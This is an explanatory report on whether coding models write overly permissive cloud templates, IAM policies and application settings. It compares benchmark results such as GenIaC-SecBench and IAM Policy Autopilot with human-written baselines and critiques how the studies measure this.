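# Do coding models default to permissive configurations, and why?

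## What is a permissive configuration, and what would show that a model defaults to one?

A permissive configuration is a setting that allows more access, or enforces fewer checks, than the task needs. Examples include a storage area that anyone on the internet can read when only three employees need the files, and a login check that a programmer switched off for testing and never switched back on. Engineers have made such mistakes for decades. Coding models, the language models that write software on request, can make them too, because they write the settings along with the program. These settings determine which data a program may read, which machines accept connections from outside, and what a stranger sees when a page crashes. People often describe only what the software should do, without saying how open or restricted access should be. The access settings a model writes in those cases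 are its default.

A model acquires its defaults in two broad stages of training. In initial training, it learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes public code. In post-training, developers may show it worked examples of good answers, as *GenSIaC* (2025) does to make models write safer cloud templates. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Either stage could create or remove a tendency to grant broad access.

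### A small upload service

For example, a small service might store files that visitors upload through a web page. A Python program, running on a server the service's owner rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), puts each file into a bucket, a named storage area in AWS's storage service, S3. The visitor can fetch the file later.

The owner could create the bucket and the server by clicking through AWS's website. With infrastructure as code, the owner instead lists them in a text file, called a template, and a tool such as Terraform creates everything on the list. Each item, such as the bucket, the server, or the rules about who may connect, is called a resource. In *Compared to What?*, a study of model-written and human-written templates, Shaw (2026) points out that mistakes here matter more than an ordinary dormant bug, because the tool builds whatever the template declares, with whatever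 exposure it specifies.

The program needs permission to use the bucket. AWS grants permissions through IAM policies (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management). A policy is a document whose statements give an effect, Allow or Deny, then a set of actions, the resources they apply to and, optionally, conditions. The core of a tight policy for the upload service takes three lines:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
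"Action": ["s3:PutObject", "s3:GetObject"],
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-uploads/*"
```

The two actions store a file and fetch one, and the last line confines them to the bucket named example-uploads. The asterisk is a wildcard, which matches anything in its place, here any file name. A broad policy uses the wildcard for everything:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "*",
"Resource": "*"
```

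The upload program can now read every other bucket in the account, delete databases and create new administrators, though visitors notice no difference. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes this policy as a familiar shortcut that developers use to avoid working out the right permissions, and then put off tightening indefinitely.

Anyone who takes over a program gains its permissions. In an intrusion that the press reported in February 2026, the attacker had a stolen login that could change the code of cloud functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* describes how the attacker gained administrator rights by rewriting a function that ran under an overly permissive role. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*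 (2026), the stolen data included stored secrets, logs, source code and data from buckets. If the function had held only the permissions it needed, the attacker would have gained far less by rewriting it.

The server also needs a network rule. On AWS, a security group lists which addresses may connect to a machine and through which port. The web page is for everyone, so the web port, 443, should accept connections from 0.0.0.0/0, which means every internet address. Administrators reach the same machine through port 22, which carries SSH, a protocol for typing commands remotely. A tight rule accepts connections on port 22 only from the office's addresses. A broad one accepts them from 0.0.0.0/0, and AWS warns in its documentation that anyone can then reach the machine from any address. An attacker anywhere could try to log in with stolen keys or exploit a flaw in the login software. Whether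 0.0.0.0/0 is too permissive therefore depends on who needs to reach the port for the task.

The last setting is in the program itself. Flask is a toolkit for building web applications in Python. If a programmer starts a Flask application with `debug=True`, a crash opens an interactive debugger in the browser. This is useful during development, but the debugger will run any Python code typed into it. A PIN guards it, but Flask's *Debugging Application Errors* tells developers not to rely on the PIN and never to enable the debugger on a live site. The tight version leaves debug mode off. Bandit's *B201*, a rule in a program that checks Python code for security errors, names debug mode as the probable cause of the 2015 breach of the membership site Patreon.

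The risks from these settings compound. Code that a stranger types into the debugger runs with the program's permissions, so even the tight policy gives the stranger access to the uploaded files, and the broad one gives access to the account.

### Least privilege and secure defaults

Two principles of computer security, both about half a century old, explain the preference for the tight versions. Least privilege means that every program and user gets only the access its task requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. Secure defaults means that programs and users start with no access, and someone has to grant each permission. IAM follows this second principle by denying any request that no policy explicitly allows, as Filieri and colleagues explain.

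The argument for secure defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to grant a permission, the program fails and somebody fixes it the same day. But a forgotten restriction can leave a gap open for years, because the program works and normal use never touches the gap. The same is true of code from a model, since a quick test of the upload service will fail if the policy is too tight but pass if it is far too broad.

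### Omission, commission and the platform's own defaults

A model can fall short by leaving out a protection or by adding something dangerous. The compliance company Vanta distinguishes these failures in *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), which tests model-written code against SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that hold customer data. It calls a missing control, such as access logging that the code never turns on, an omission, and a dangerous act, such as making a bucket public, a commission. Vanta decided in advance to weigh commissions more heavily. The distinction is not always clear, though. Vanta classifies a download page that anyone can use without logging in as a commission, but it could as easily be called a missing check.

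How much an omission matters depends on the platform's default. According to *Heads-Up*, an announcement on AWS's news blog, every S3 bucket created since April 2023 blocks public access automatically, so a template that never mentions public access produces a private bucket. AWS also explains that the default security group lets in no traffic from the internet. Flask leaves debug mode off unless someone turns it on. Omitting these settings is therefore fairly safe for each part of the upload service, and a model has to write something to open it up.

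A scorer who ignores the cloud provider's defaults will overstate how permissive a model's configuration is. On one of Vanta's tasks, a command-line tool for S3, two models each produced 7 of 15 expected controls, or 47%. Two of the missing controls were encryption and the block on public access, which AWS now applies to new buckets automatically. Counting them raises the score to 60%. The controls still missing included access logging and a rule refusing unencrypted connections, which AWS does not apply automatically.

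No platform supplies the checks that belong to an application's own logic. For example, neither AWS nor Flask checks by default that the visitor requesting a file is the one who uploaded it. If the model leaves that check out, every visitor can read every file, so the omission can be as permissive as a wildcard.

### Why the prompt must state only the function

A test of a model's defaults has to use prompts that don't specify security settings. Shaw sorts prompts into three classes. A functional-only prompt states only the task, such as "Write Terraform for a service that stores uploaded files." Adding "in a private bucket" makes the prompt secure-prescriptive, because it requests a protection. Adding "with the SSH port open" instead makes it insecure-prescriptive. A model that then opens port 22 is following an instruction, so its answer doesn't show what it would have done by default.

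The first version of Shaw's study wrongly described its 100 prompts as functional-only. An outside researcher found that most of them specified either a secure or an insecure configuration, and Shaw's corrected count was 15 functional-only prompts.

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) reports that only 7% of outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini were fully secure across 89 scenarios. The researchers built those scenarios from insecure patterns in public scripts to push the models toward insecure answers, so the result bears on whether models resist or warn about a bad request and cannot show what they do by default. *The Security Gap in AI Generated Code* (2026), from the security firm IOActive, suits the question better because it uses natural requests that do not focus on security.

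### Why a human baseline

Suppose a clean functional-only test finds that a model's templates average eight security warnings per resource. Shaw objects to such numbers because they have several possible explanations. The model might write insecure configurations, it might just write more infrastructure per file, or the checking program might flag nearly everything. Running the same checks on human-written templates helps distinguish these explanations.

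The comparison has to match files by size. In the human-written templates Shaw used, warnings fall from 4.51 per resource in files with a single resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. Comparing a model's short answers with engineers' long files would make the model look worse even if it wrote exactly as engineers do. The ideal baseline would be engineers' answers to the same prompts, but Shaw had to use existing public templates, many of them curated examples and none written for those tasks.

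Engineers also grant too much access, so a model could match even a perfect human baseline and still grant more than the task needs. "Worse than an engineer" and "broader than necessary" are therefore separate claims, and a study can support one without the other.

### Three measures and what each misses

The most common measure is **findings per resource**. Scanners such as Checkov, Trivy and KICS are programs that check configuration files against a list of security rules, and each violation is a finding. The measure is the number of findings divided by the number of resources the template declares, so a template with ten findings and four resources scores 2.5.

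A finding means that a file departs from a rule, not that anyone could break in, and often it has little to do with access. Of the 38,803 findings in Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, 4,554 concern networking and 2,849 concern identity and permissions, together about 19%. Logging and encryption make up another 11%, and the rest are labeled "Other". In the published data, *GenIaC SecBench*, that label covers both housekeeping issues, such as a missing time limit for abandoning failed uploads, and access issues, such as network hubs that accept connection requests automatically. The 19% figure therefore understates the share of findings related to access by an unknown amount.

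The result also depends heavily on the choice of scanner. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave Claude Opus 4 detailed security instructions and ran its templates through two scanners. The pass rate was 92.5% with Trivy and 23.1% with Checkov.

The **overpermissioning factor** is much closer to the definition of a permissive configuration, though it covers only access policies. It divides the number of actions a policy allows, with wildcards expanded, by the number in the smallest policy that works. Filieri and colleagues find that smallest policy by starting from one that works, removing actions, rerunning the application, and keeping whatever it cannot run without. Reading the code would not reveal every required action. For example, if the upload service's bucket encrypts files with a customer-managed key, S3 has to request a data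 key on the program's behalf, so the policy must allow `kms:GenerateDataKey` even though that action does not appear in the program's code.

If we ignore that encryption, the smallest policy for the upload service has two actions. A policy that also allows deleting files scores 3/2, or 1.5. The broad policy scores above 10,000, because AWS has more than 20,000 actions. But a policy with the right two actions and `"Resource": "*"` scores a perfect 1, even though it lets the program read every file in every bucket in the account. Filieri and colleagues count only actions because resources and conditions have no fixed total. An extra action can also offset a missing one. A policy that allows storing and deleting files but not fetching them scores 1, even though the service does not work with it.

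The **share of expected controls present** is the fraction of a checklist that the code satisfies. Vanta wrote 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each task before generating any code. The measure catches missing controls even when no line of code is faulty. But it gives a missing retention schedule the same weight as a missing restriction on who can download a file, and another auditor would have written a different list. Results depend heavily on which items are listed. When Vanta's separate list of dangerous acts had four entries, it matched nothing in 16 pieces of code. After Vanta added five more, it matched three serious defects in the same files, one of them the Flask debugger in an upload handler.

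A person or program then has to check each configuration against the list. Vanta's first-pass scorer, which was deliberately simple and matched text patterns, flagged a template for open ingress even though the matched line rejected 0.0.0.0/0. It also passed a database that, outside production, would discard its data on deletion, because a condition computed the setting and the value that would have triggered a flag never appeared in the text.

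## How open is the cloud infrastructure that models write, compared with what engineers write?

The most direct comparison is GenIaC-SecBench, a benchmark Shaw published in August 2026. It reports about 3.5 times as many scanner findings per resource in models' templates as in engineers' templates. Models probably do write more flagged configuration than the engineers in this sample, but the true gap looks closer to a factor of two. The benchmark also counts findings of every kind, not only those about access, so the ratio is a limited measure of how open the templates are.

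One of the tested models wrote the 100 task descriptions. Sixty involve a single service, and forty require larger systems that combine networks, identities, databases and monitoring. Shaw gave the tasks to nine models from six companies and ran some of the models in more than one reasoning mode, which makes 12 configurations. The standing instruction for each model was to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready templates. It did not mention security, although "production-ready" might encourage some caution. The models produced 1,196 of a possible 1,200 files, and the other four exceeded the models' output limits. Checkov, Trivy and KICS then scanned every file, along with 634 templates by human engineers.

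### Why the files must be the same size

Longer files have fewer findings per resource largely for reasons unrelated to security. Suppose a template declares one storage bucket and the scanners report six missing protections, for a score of 6. An engineer then adds two resources, one that turns on access logging and one that keeps old versions of files. This removes two findings and leaves four across three resources, so the score drops to 1.3. More than half of that drop comes from dividing by three instead of one.

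The engineers' files in Shaw's sample declare 5.3 resources on average. The models' files declare about 3 on simple tasks and about 50 on complex ones. An unmatched comparison therefore makes models look terrible on simple tasks and respectable on complex ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a median of 3.37 findings per resource on simple tasks and 0.49 on complex tasks, while the engineers' median was 1.00. Shaw's size-matched comparison gives these ratios:

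| Resources in the file | Models' findings per resource, as a multiple of the engineers' |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

The headline figure is a weighted average of these ratios. It is 3.50 across all configurations and between 3.21 and 3.87 for each one. But the unweighted average of the six ratios is only 2.5, and five of the six are at or below 2.4. For a weighted average to reach 3.5, the one-resource files must have between 44% and 60% of the weight, so the headline figure depends mostly on the smallest files.

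Shaw warns that reviewers tend to approve a five-line bucket definition with little scrutiny and study a large architecture closely, even though models compare worst with engineers in short files.

### A counting problem in the smallest files

The measurement is also weakest for the one-resource group. Shaw's program for counting resources works best on Terraform. It undercounts in two other formats that the models wrote: CloudFormation, AWS's template language, and Kubernetes files, which describe how to run programs across a group of machines. The program found an average of 0.90 resources in the models' CloudFormation files, although a template must declare at least one, according to AWS's *Working with CloudFormation templates*. If a file declares five resources but the program counts only one, the file is placed in the one-resource group and all its findings are attributed to a single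 resource.

Shaw warns readers not to compare formats for this reason, but the pooled comparison seems to include the miscounted files. It covers 999 files, and the models wrote only 956 in Terraform and ARM, the format for Microsoft's Azure cloud, so at least 43 must be CloudFormation or Kubernetes. The scores also suggest that miscounted files were included. Engineers' one-resource files average 4.51 findings, so a ratio of 4.9 implies about 22 per resource for the models. That is between the models' overall averages for CloudFormation (18.7) and Kubernetes (29.1), and far above their average for Terraform (4.6).

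Terraform allows a cleaner check, since it accounts for 836 of the 1,196 files. The models averaged 4.60 findings per resource there, against 2.75 for the engineers. The models' Terraform files were also about ten times as long, which should have lowered their average, so miscounting alone doesn't explain the gap. The groups of files with 2 to 20 resources are probably the best guide to its size, and they suggest that the models had about twice as many findings per resource as the engineers.

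### How much of the gap comes from obeying the prompt?

The outside researcher who corrected Shaw's description of the prompts was Chauhan, whose own *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) tests how well models repair faulty templates. Chauhan sorted the prompts under different rules from Shaw's, and Shaw reports both sets of results. In this table, each ratio again compares models with engineers at equal file size:

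| Prompt class | Shaw's sorting | Chauhan's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure-prescriptive | 52 prompts, 3.72 times | 49 prompts, 3.73 times |
| Secure-prescriptive | 33 prompts, 2.39 times | 41 prompts, 3.38 times |
| Functional-only | 15 prompts, 4.01 times | 10 prompts, 2.50 times |
| All | 100 prompts, 3.50 times | 100 prompts, 3.50 times |

Requests for insecure settings are most common among the simple tasks, which were deliberately framed as security decisions. Such requests appear in 43 of the 60 simple tasks. Those 43 prompts produced 73% of the findings on simple tasks by Shaw's sorting and 84% by Chauhan's.

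Obeying insecure prompts doesn't explain the whole gap. When Shaw drops every insecure-prescriptive prompt, each configuration is still at 2.40 to 3.87 times the engineers' level under one sorting and 2.48 to 4.21 times under the other. Models exceeded the engineers' level even on prompts that requested protections. A model asked for a private bucket may produce one that lacks logging, replication and other things the scanners check for.

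Only the functional-only prompts bear on defaults, and there are too few of them to give a stable ratio. The two sortings agree on 75 of the 100 prompts. They differ mainly on complex tasks that mix instructions, such as private connections to internal services alongside a public load balancer, which spreads visitors' traffic over several machines. Moving a few of these prompts in or out of the functional-only class shifts its ratio from 4.01 to 2.50. The class contains 149 files under Shaw's sorting, but up to 12 of them answer the same prompt, so the evidence is closer to 15 observations than to 149. Shaw therefore declines to claim that the benchmark measures models' defaults. Both ratios are well above 1, which is weak evidence that models add flagged configuration even when the prompt doesn't encourage it, though the counting problem may inflate both.

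The prompts also affect another of Shaw's conclusions. Shaw argues that switching vendors would not help much, and that the cause probably lies in training data the vendors share, because all 12 configurations fell in a narrow band. But a prompt that requests an open SSH port pushes every model that follows it toward the same finding, and the band is wider when those prompts are excluded.

### Whose templates are the human baseline?

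According to the dataset's page, *GenIaC SecBench*, the 634 human templates come from three public repositories: aws-cloudformation-templates, iac-model-evaluation and iac-eval. None of the three is a sample of what engineers deploy at work.

The first is AWS's own collection of examples. AWS tells contributors to grant least privilege and remove passwords from their files, and a member of its staff reviews each submission. The templates also pass a basic set of security rules before publication, with exceptions where a rule would distract from the point of an example. An ordinary company's templates may go through no such screening, so models would look worse compared with this collection than with typical engineers' work.

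Other features of the samples could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. AWS warns that its examples are not production-ready, and an example that omits logging and backups for readability will produce findings for both. The third repository belongs to *IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 458 cloud tasks that tests whether models can build what a user describes. Its solutions were meant to satisfy the task, not necessarily to be hardened. Shaw does not claim to know which bias is larger.

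The sample may also be smaller than it looks, because many templates are probably counted twice. Contributors to AWS's collection write each template in YAML, and AWS's scripts generate a JSON copy. Shaw's corpus contains 198 YAML files and 188 JSON files, with nearly identical average sizes (7.18 and 7.06 resources) and scores (2.62 and 2.65 findings per resource). If most of the JSON files are copies, the human baseline contains closer to 450 separate templates, and AWS's screened examples are overrepresented in it.

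### How much of this is about access?

Networking and identity findings are the most common among the named categories, and Shaw notes that open network rules and broad role grants are familiar failures in human-written templates too. But the category counts cover only the models' files. The comparison with engineers counts all findings together, so the factor of two or 3.5 could reflect extra openness, missing housekeeping, or both.

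The published findings for one file show how mixed the count is. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the file for one of the complex AWS tasks. KICS reported many times that the file's network access control lists, which filter traffic at the edge of a section of a private network, allowed unrestricted SSH and remote desktop connections. Checkov also flagged the remote desktop rule, so the count includes the same weakness more than once. Opening these lists to everyone does loosen security, but each machine's security group still filters traffic, so the finding doesn't establish that a stranger could reach a machine. Other findings for the file were that a bucket sends no event notifications and that a database lacks a performance monitor, neither of which gives anyone access.

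Trivy and KICS rated about 18% of their findings high or critical and half low or informational, though severity ratings are only a rough guide to which findings are serious. Only 27% to 35% of files from the leading models passed a check that their fields match what the cloud provider accepts. The rest would expose nothing until an engineer repaired and deployed them, and the engineer might notice an open port while making the repairs.

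### What models write when nobody mentions security

Two other studies used prompts closer to the functional-only kind, though neither scanned human templates for comparison.

Vargas and colleagues took 17 tasks from IaC-Eval, covering storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. They gave each task to three large commercial models and four smaller open ones, using prompts with three levels of detail about security. The first level didn't mention security, the second added general guidelines such as encrypting data and blocking public access, and the third listed specific Checkov and Trivy rules and the settings that satisfy them. A template passed Checkov only if it violated none of Checkov's AWS rules, and passed Trivy only if it had no findings of medium severity or worse.

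The table gives the number of templates that passed Trivy, then the number that passed Checkov. "Claude" refers to Claude Opus 4.5, which the study labels Claude Opus 4.

| Model | No security wording | General guidelines | Specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 / 0 | 105 / 4 | 124 / 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 84 / 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 / 0 | 51 / 0 | 24 / 2 |

Each model wrote more than a hundred valid templates at each level, so only a few percent passed even the more lenient scanner when the prompts had no security wording. Half of the prompts at every level also included an example of a secure configuration, but the example made almost no difference. This suggests that the models used it as a guide to format and did not copy its protections.

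General guidelines greatly improved the Trivy results, especially for Claude. The models could evidently write many of these protections but left them out when the prompt didn't mention them. Listing specific rules helped Claude further but hurt GPT-5.4, which fell from 51 passes to 24. According to Vargas and colleagues, the longer instructions led it to build more elaborate encryption and logging setups, with complex dependencies that Trivy could not resolve. The small open models passed almost nothing at any level.

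These pass rates are good evidence that the templates leave out protections but much weaker evidence that they are open, since a template can fail a rule for omitting a protection that AWS applies anyway. A different test is needed to count how many of the first-level templates would expose something once deployed.

In the second study, *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave all 458 IaC-Eval tasks to 11 models available in 2025, five from OpenAI and six open ones. Each model could correct its template up to four times if a validator reported errors. The validator checked only whether the template was well formed, so the models got no feedback about security. Checkov then found an average of about five to fifteen violations per template, depending on task difficulty.

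In every model's output, between 72% and 77% of these violations were low in severity or informational, and none was critical. But GPT-5.1-codex-mini, one of the newest models in the test, produced 253 high-severity violations, or roughly one for every two templates. Models that declared more kinds of resource also produced more violations, the same effect of size that Shaw had to remove.

IaC-Eval could supply a better human baseline than any study has used so far. It includes a reference solution for each task, and Hase and colleagues already checked whether the models' templates declared the same resources as these solutions. Running Checkov on the templates and the solutions would compare model and human answers to the same requests, avoiding the mismatch in tasks in Shaw's comparison. However, the solutions were written for a benchmark and may be sparser than working infrastructure.

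### Why two scanners can disagree so widely

At the third prompt level, Claude's pass rates on Trivy and Checkov were very different for the same 134 templates. Of these, 31 passed both, 93 passed only Trivy, and 10 failed both. Vargas and colleagues found no template from any model at this level that passed Checkov but failed Trivy.

The severity cutoff is part of the explanation, because Trivy's low-severity findings didn't count against a template, while any Checkov violation did. Shaw notes that Checkov rates severity only with a commercial subscription, so users without one can't easily apply the same filter. The two programs also have different aims. Checkov checks for a broad range of good practices, including many about recovery and record-keeping. The violations it reported most often at this level were missing event notifications on buckets (583 times), missing copies of buckets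 in a second region (534) and missing logs of network traffic (229). A bucket can violate both bucket rules and still be private and encrypted.

Requiring a configuration to pass every rule magnifies the difference. If a model satisfies each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy two rules together 81% of the time but ten rules only 35% of the time. A scanner with a few more demanding rules can therefore produce a far lower pass rate for nearly the same configuration. Shaw's totals suggest that this effect is large. Across the 1,196 files in GenIaC-SecBench, Trivy reported only 23% fewer findings than Checkov, whereas Claude's pass rates differed fourfold.

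Checkov's pass rate is less useful than Trivy's for studying permissive defaults, because a configuration can fail Checkov just for lacking a backup copy. Trivy's pass rate also combines access with encryption and logging. A better measure would count only violations of rules about who can reach or use a resource, and then check each violation against the platform's own defaults.

Scanner reports can still help a model correct its work. Vargas and colleagues gave the models the raw reports and asked them to revise their templates. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy was 17.7% for all its original templates and 61.4% for its revisions. Claude's pass rate on Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8%.

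Chauhan found a larger effect on a small set of deliberately faulty Terraform files. Models told only to fix the security problem removed the targeted public exposure without creating a new fault in 17% of attempts. When they received details of the fault and up to two rounds of feedback, the figure rose to 94%. Only six files tested this kind of fault, across three models. Some files contained several faults, and a model given only the general instruction could fix the wrong one. In one case, the scanner had flagged an unencrypted disk, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the machine's public internet address, which tightened access but left the disk unencrypted.

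### Do reasoning and newer models help?

Shaw tested whether deliberation helps Claude Opus 4.6 avoid problems such as open ports. The test compared ordinary generation, an added instruction to reason step by step, and extended thinking, a built-in mode in which the model works through a problem before answering. On simple tasks, extended thinking reduced findings per resource by 13.2%. The step-by-step instruction reduced them by 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A 13% reduction would lower a ratio of 3.5 to about 3.0.

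Even that small benefit is uncertain. Extended thinking required a higher temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and this may also have affected the results. The differences between Claude's three modes were also no longer statistically significant when Shaw compared all 12 configurations with one another and corrected for the number of comparisons.

The model also barely used the reasoning feature. On complex tasks, it used a median of 151 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning and 18,533 for its answers. Shaw suggests that the model may recall cloud templates rather than work through them as problems. The experiment does not show what would happen if a model did substantial reasoning about who needs access.

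There are some signs of progress between generations. On Shaw's simple tasks, the median was 6.88 findings per resource for GPT-4o and 3.25 for GPT-5, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, Hase and colleagues found more total violations across the benchmark for GPT-5-mini (3,925) than for the older GPT-4o-mini (3,056), at least partly because newer models tended to declare more resources. A newer model may therefore produce templates with fewer problems per resource but more problems overall. No published test of cloud templates appears to cover models released since autumn 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap with engineers has narrowed since Shaw measured it.

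## Do models grant programs more permissions than they need?

Excess permissions can be measured more precisely in IAM policies than in cloud templates, because each policy specifies which actions a program may perform. Filieri and colleagues at AWS ran the most careful test of this kind and presented it in October 2026 at ASE, a software engineering conference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote policies that allowed only about 45% more actions than the programs needed. But with the plainest prompt, three quarters of its policies did not work, often because it left resource names blank. These results partly contradict the common claim that models grant broad permissions. However, Filieri and colleagues counted only actions, and a policy can be too broad in other ways.

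### Finding the smallest policy that works

To measure excess permissions, the researchers first found each program's smallest working policy by removing actions from the policy and rerunning the program. They used delta debugging, which saves time by removing actions in groups.

Suppose the upload service starts with eight permitted actions but needs only two, one to store a file (`s3:PutObject`) and one to request an encryption key. If the researchers remove four unnecessary actions together, uploads still work, so one test eliminates half the list. If they then remove a pair that includes `s3:PutObject`, the upload fails. They restore the pair, test each action separately, and continue until only the two necessary actions remain.

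The result depends on what the program does during the test. If the upload service also deleted old files once a month and the test never triggered a deletion, permission to delete would look unnecessary. Filieri and colleagues used small programs, which reduces this risk. They also made sure the programs failed on errors, because a program that kept running after being refused a permission would seem not to need it.

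### Few extra actions, but many broken policies

The test covered ten small applications, each written in Python, Java, Go and TypeScript. The model received the program's code and a request for a policy "which allows me to execute this application". The researchers did not ask for least privilege, to avoid making the task harder. The plain prompt is therefore functional-only, and the answers to it reflect the model's defaults. Two other prompts added an instruction about how to fill in the resources. The researchers ran every combination five times with unhelpful files from a surrounding project and five times without them, producing 1,200 policies.

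The overpermissioning factor averaged about 1.45 across all prompts, which would mean a policy with 29 actions for a program that needs 20. The policies contained about 97% of the actions the programs required, and about 70% of the actions the policies allowed were necessary.

AWS's ready-made policies were far broader. AWS offers 1,473 "managed policies", such as one for read-only access to S3, and advises developers to start with them and tighten access later. For each application, the researchers computed the combination of managed policies that met its needs while allowing the fewest actions. These combinations still allowed an average of 51 times as many actions as the minimum, and a developer choosing by hand would probably allow even more.

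The model's policies were much less reliable than they were broad. This table gives the share that let the program run:

| Instruction about resources | Program code only | With project files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 19% |
| Fill in placeholders, and use a wildcard if unsure | 90% | 83% |
| Always write `"Resource": "*"` | 90% | 88% |

Without an instruction about placeholders, the model often wrote a resource such as `arn:aws:s3:::${BucketName}/data/*`, with a placeholder in place of the bucket's name. Placeholders were probably the main cause of failure, since that instruction alone raised the pass rate from 25% to 90%. A developer could fill in the name, so the 25% figure understates how useful these policies would be to a person. It is a fairer measure for an automated system that applies whatever the model writes.

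When the model was given only the program's code, every remaining failure under the two longer prompts came from one application. Its policy needed `kms:GenerateDataKey`, the encryption permission that does not appear in a program's code, and the model almost always omitted it. A single missing action may stop the program, so policies with 97% of the required actions can still fail.

Filieri and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because they built IAM Policy Autopilot, a tool that derives policies from code by fixed rules. Their tool allowed 2.2 to 4.4 times the minimum permissions, depending on the programming language, so the model's policies were narrower. That result deserves some extra trust because it goes against the researchers' interest. The gap is partly deliberate. AWS said when announcing the tool that it prioritizes a working program over minimal permissions. The pass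 rates deserve more caution, because the model had only one attempt at each policy and could not correct it after access was denied.

### A live test against developers' policies

The researchers also tested 12 components of a working chatbot that uses many AWS services. They replaced one component's policy at a time with a policy from the model, sent requests through the chatbot, and searched its logs for refusals. They used the plain prompt and the one that recommends wildcards when unsure. The table shows how many actions the policies allowed for five of the components and for all 12, taking the median of five attempts by the model:

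| Component | Developers | Model, plain prompt | Model, wildcards if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload handler | 88 | 43 | 36 |
| Document deletion | 79 | 21 | 29 |
| Chat request handler | 339 | 212 | 211 |
| Web crawler | 84 | 17 | 188 |
| Database workspace creation | 22 | 12 | 186 |
| All 12 components | 937 | 420 | 814 |

The components worked in 20 of 60 trials with the plain prompt and in 56 of 60 with the wildcard prompt. The policies written with the wildcard prompt allowed somewhat fewer actions in total than the developers' own, and were narrower for nine of the 12 components.

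Under the wildcard prompt, three very broad policies, for the chat request handler, web crawler and workspace creation, account for 585 of the 814 actions the model allowed. On the other nine components, the model allowed 229 actions and the developers allowed 492. Filieri and colleagues attribute the high counts to wildcards that cover a whole service, such as `bedrock-agentcore:*`, which expands to 148 actions. Bedrock AgentCore is fairly new, so the model may have used a wildcard because it could not name the individual actions, though the experiment did not test this.

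The prompt's wording also seems to have mattered. One prompt recommended wildcards for placeholders, which mostly stand for resource names. Yet the number of *actions* also nearly doubled compared with the plain prompt, and almost all of the increase came from the web crawler and workspace creation. The model may have taken advice about unknown names as permission to be broad in general. But the chat request handler had over 200 actions even with the plain prompt, so the advice cannot be the only cause.

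In the one component that still failed regularly, the model made the opposite error and granted too little access. The component had to read a stored setting. The model allowed the correct action but wrongly guessed that the setting's name would contain "ConfigParameter", so AWS refused the request.

This test had no minimal policies for comparison, because finding them would have required rerunning the whole chatbot after removing each permission. Some of the developers' extra permissions may also serve functions that the test never used. The result shows that the model usually allowed fewer actions than these developers did, but not how close it came to least privilege.

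### What a count of actions misses

The prompts that made the model's policies work did so partly by widening the resources they covered. The overpermissioning factor ignores resources, so the policies could grant far more access than needed despite the 1.45 figure. Under the plain prompt, the model seems to have favored specific resources, since naming them produced the placeholders, but the researchers did not measure this.

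Ordinary checks can also miss access policies that apply to every resource. *TerraProbe* (2026) describes nine model-written repairs to Terraform files that passed every automated check even though the access policy still contained `"Resource": "*"`.

A policy can also be too broad because it lacks a condition, which a count of the actions it allows would not reveal. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave a model 372 access rules in plain English and asked it to translate each into Rego, a language for access policies. With a single prompt, the model dropped the condition in 60% of the rules that depended on ownership, such as a rule that users may edit only their own records. It also dropped 44% of the conditions that depended on a record's status. In one type of error the paper describes, a rule about "the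 assigned nurse" becomes a rule about every nurse.

The same model mishandled 62.5% of the rules that forbade something. It often set the system to refuse actions by default but wrote no rule against the specific action. The default blocks that action only until another rule allows it, so the damage depends on the rest of the system. All these percentages could come from groups as small as five, nine and eight rules, so they may be imprecise. Because the requests stated the restrictions explicitly, the experiment shows that a model can drop a restriction it was given, which is a different fault from a permissive default.

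*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) reports a similar result for small open models repairing faulty AWS policies. In its most demanding successful repairs, CodeLlama, the best of these models, listed specific requests instead of using broad wildcards. But in some failed repairs, it removed limits on which IP addresses could connect.

Finally, some actions are far more dangerous than others. In *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report finding 28 applications with exploitable permissions in the official collections of AWS and Alibaba Cloud. They also describe an application written by AWS in which a minor function is allowed to perform `sts:AssumeRole` on every resource. They say this one action lets the function take on any role in the customer's account, including the administrator's. Adding `sts:AssumeRole` to a policy with 20 necessary actions would raise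 its overpermissioning factor only to 1.05.

### How much do people grant?

The developers of one chatbot are a small sample of human developers. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) studied 789 public applications made of small functions that run on AWS Lambda. The researchers used a program to trace each function's calls to AWS and infer which permissions those calls required. They found that 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. The median was 9 permissions granted and 1 required.

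The means were 683 and 2.4. The first is so high because a single wildcard can grant many permissions. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their actions had 2,878 permissions on average, and the others had about 15. Wildcards were more common for resources: 354 applications, or 45%, had a policy with `"Resource": "*"`. Hall and colleagues, too, describe administrators who grant broad access first and plan to narrow it later.

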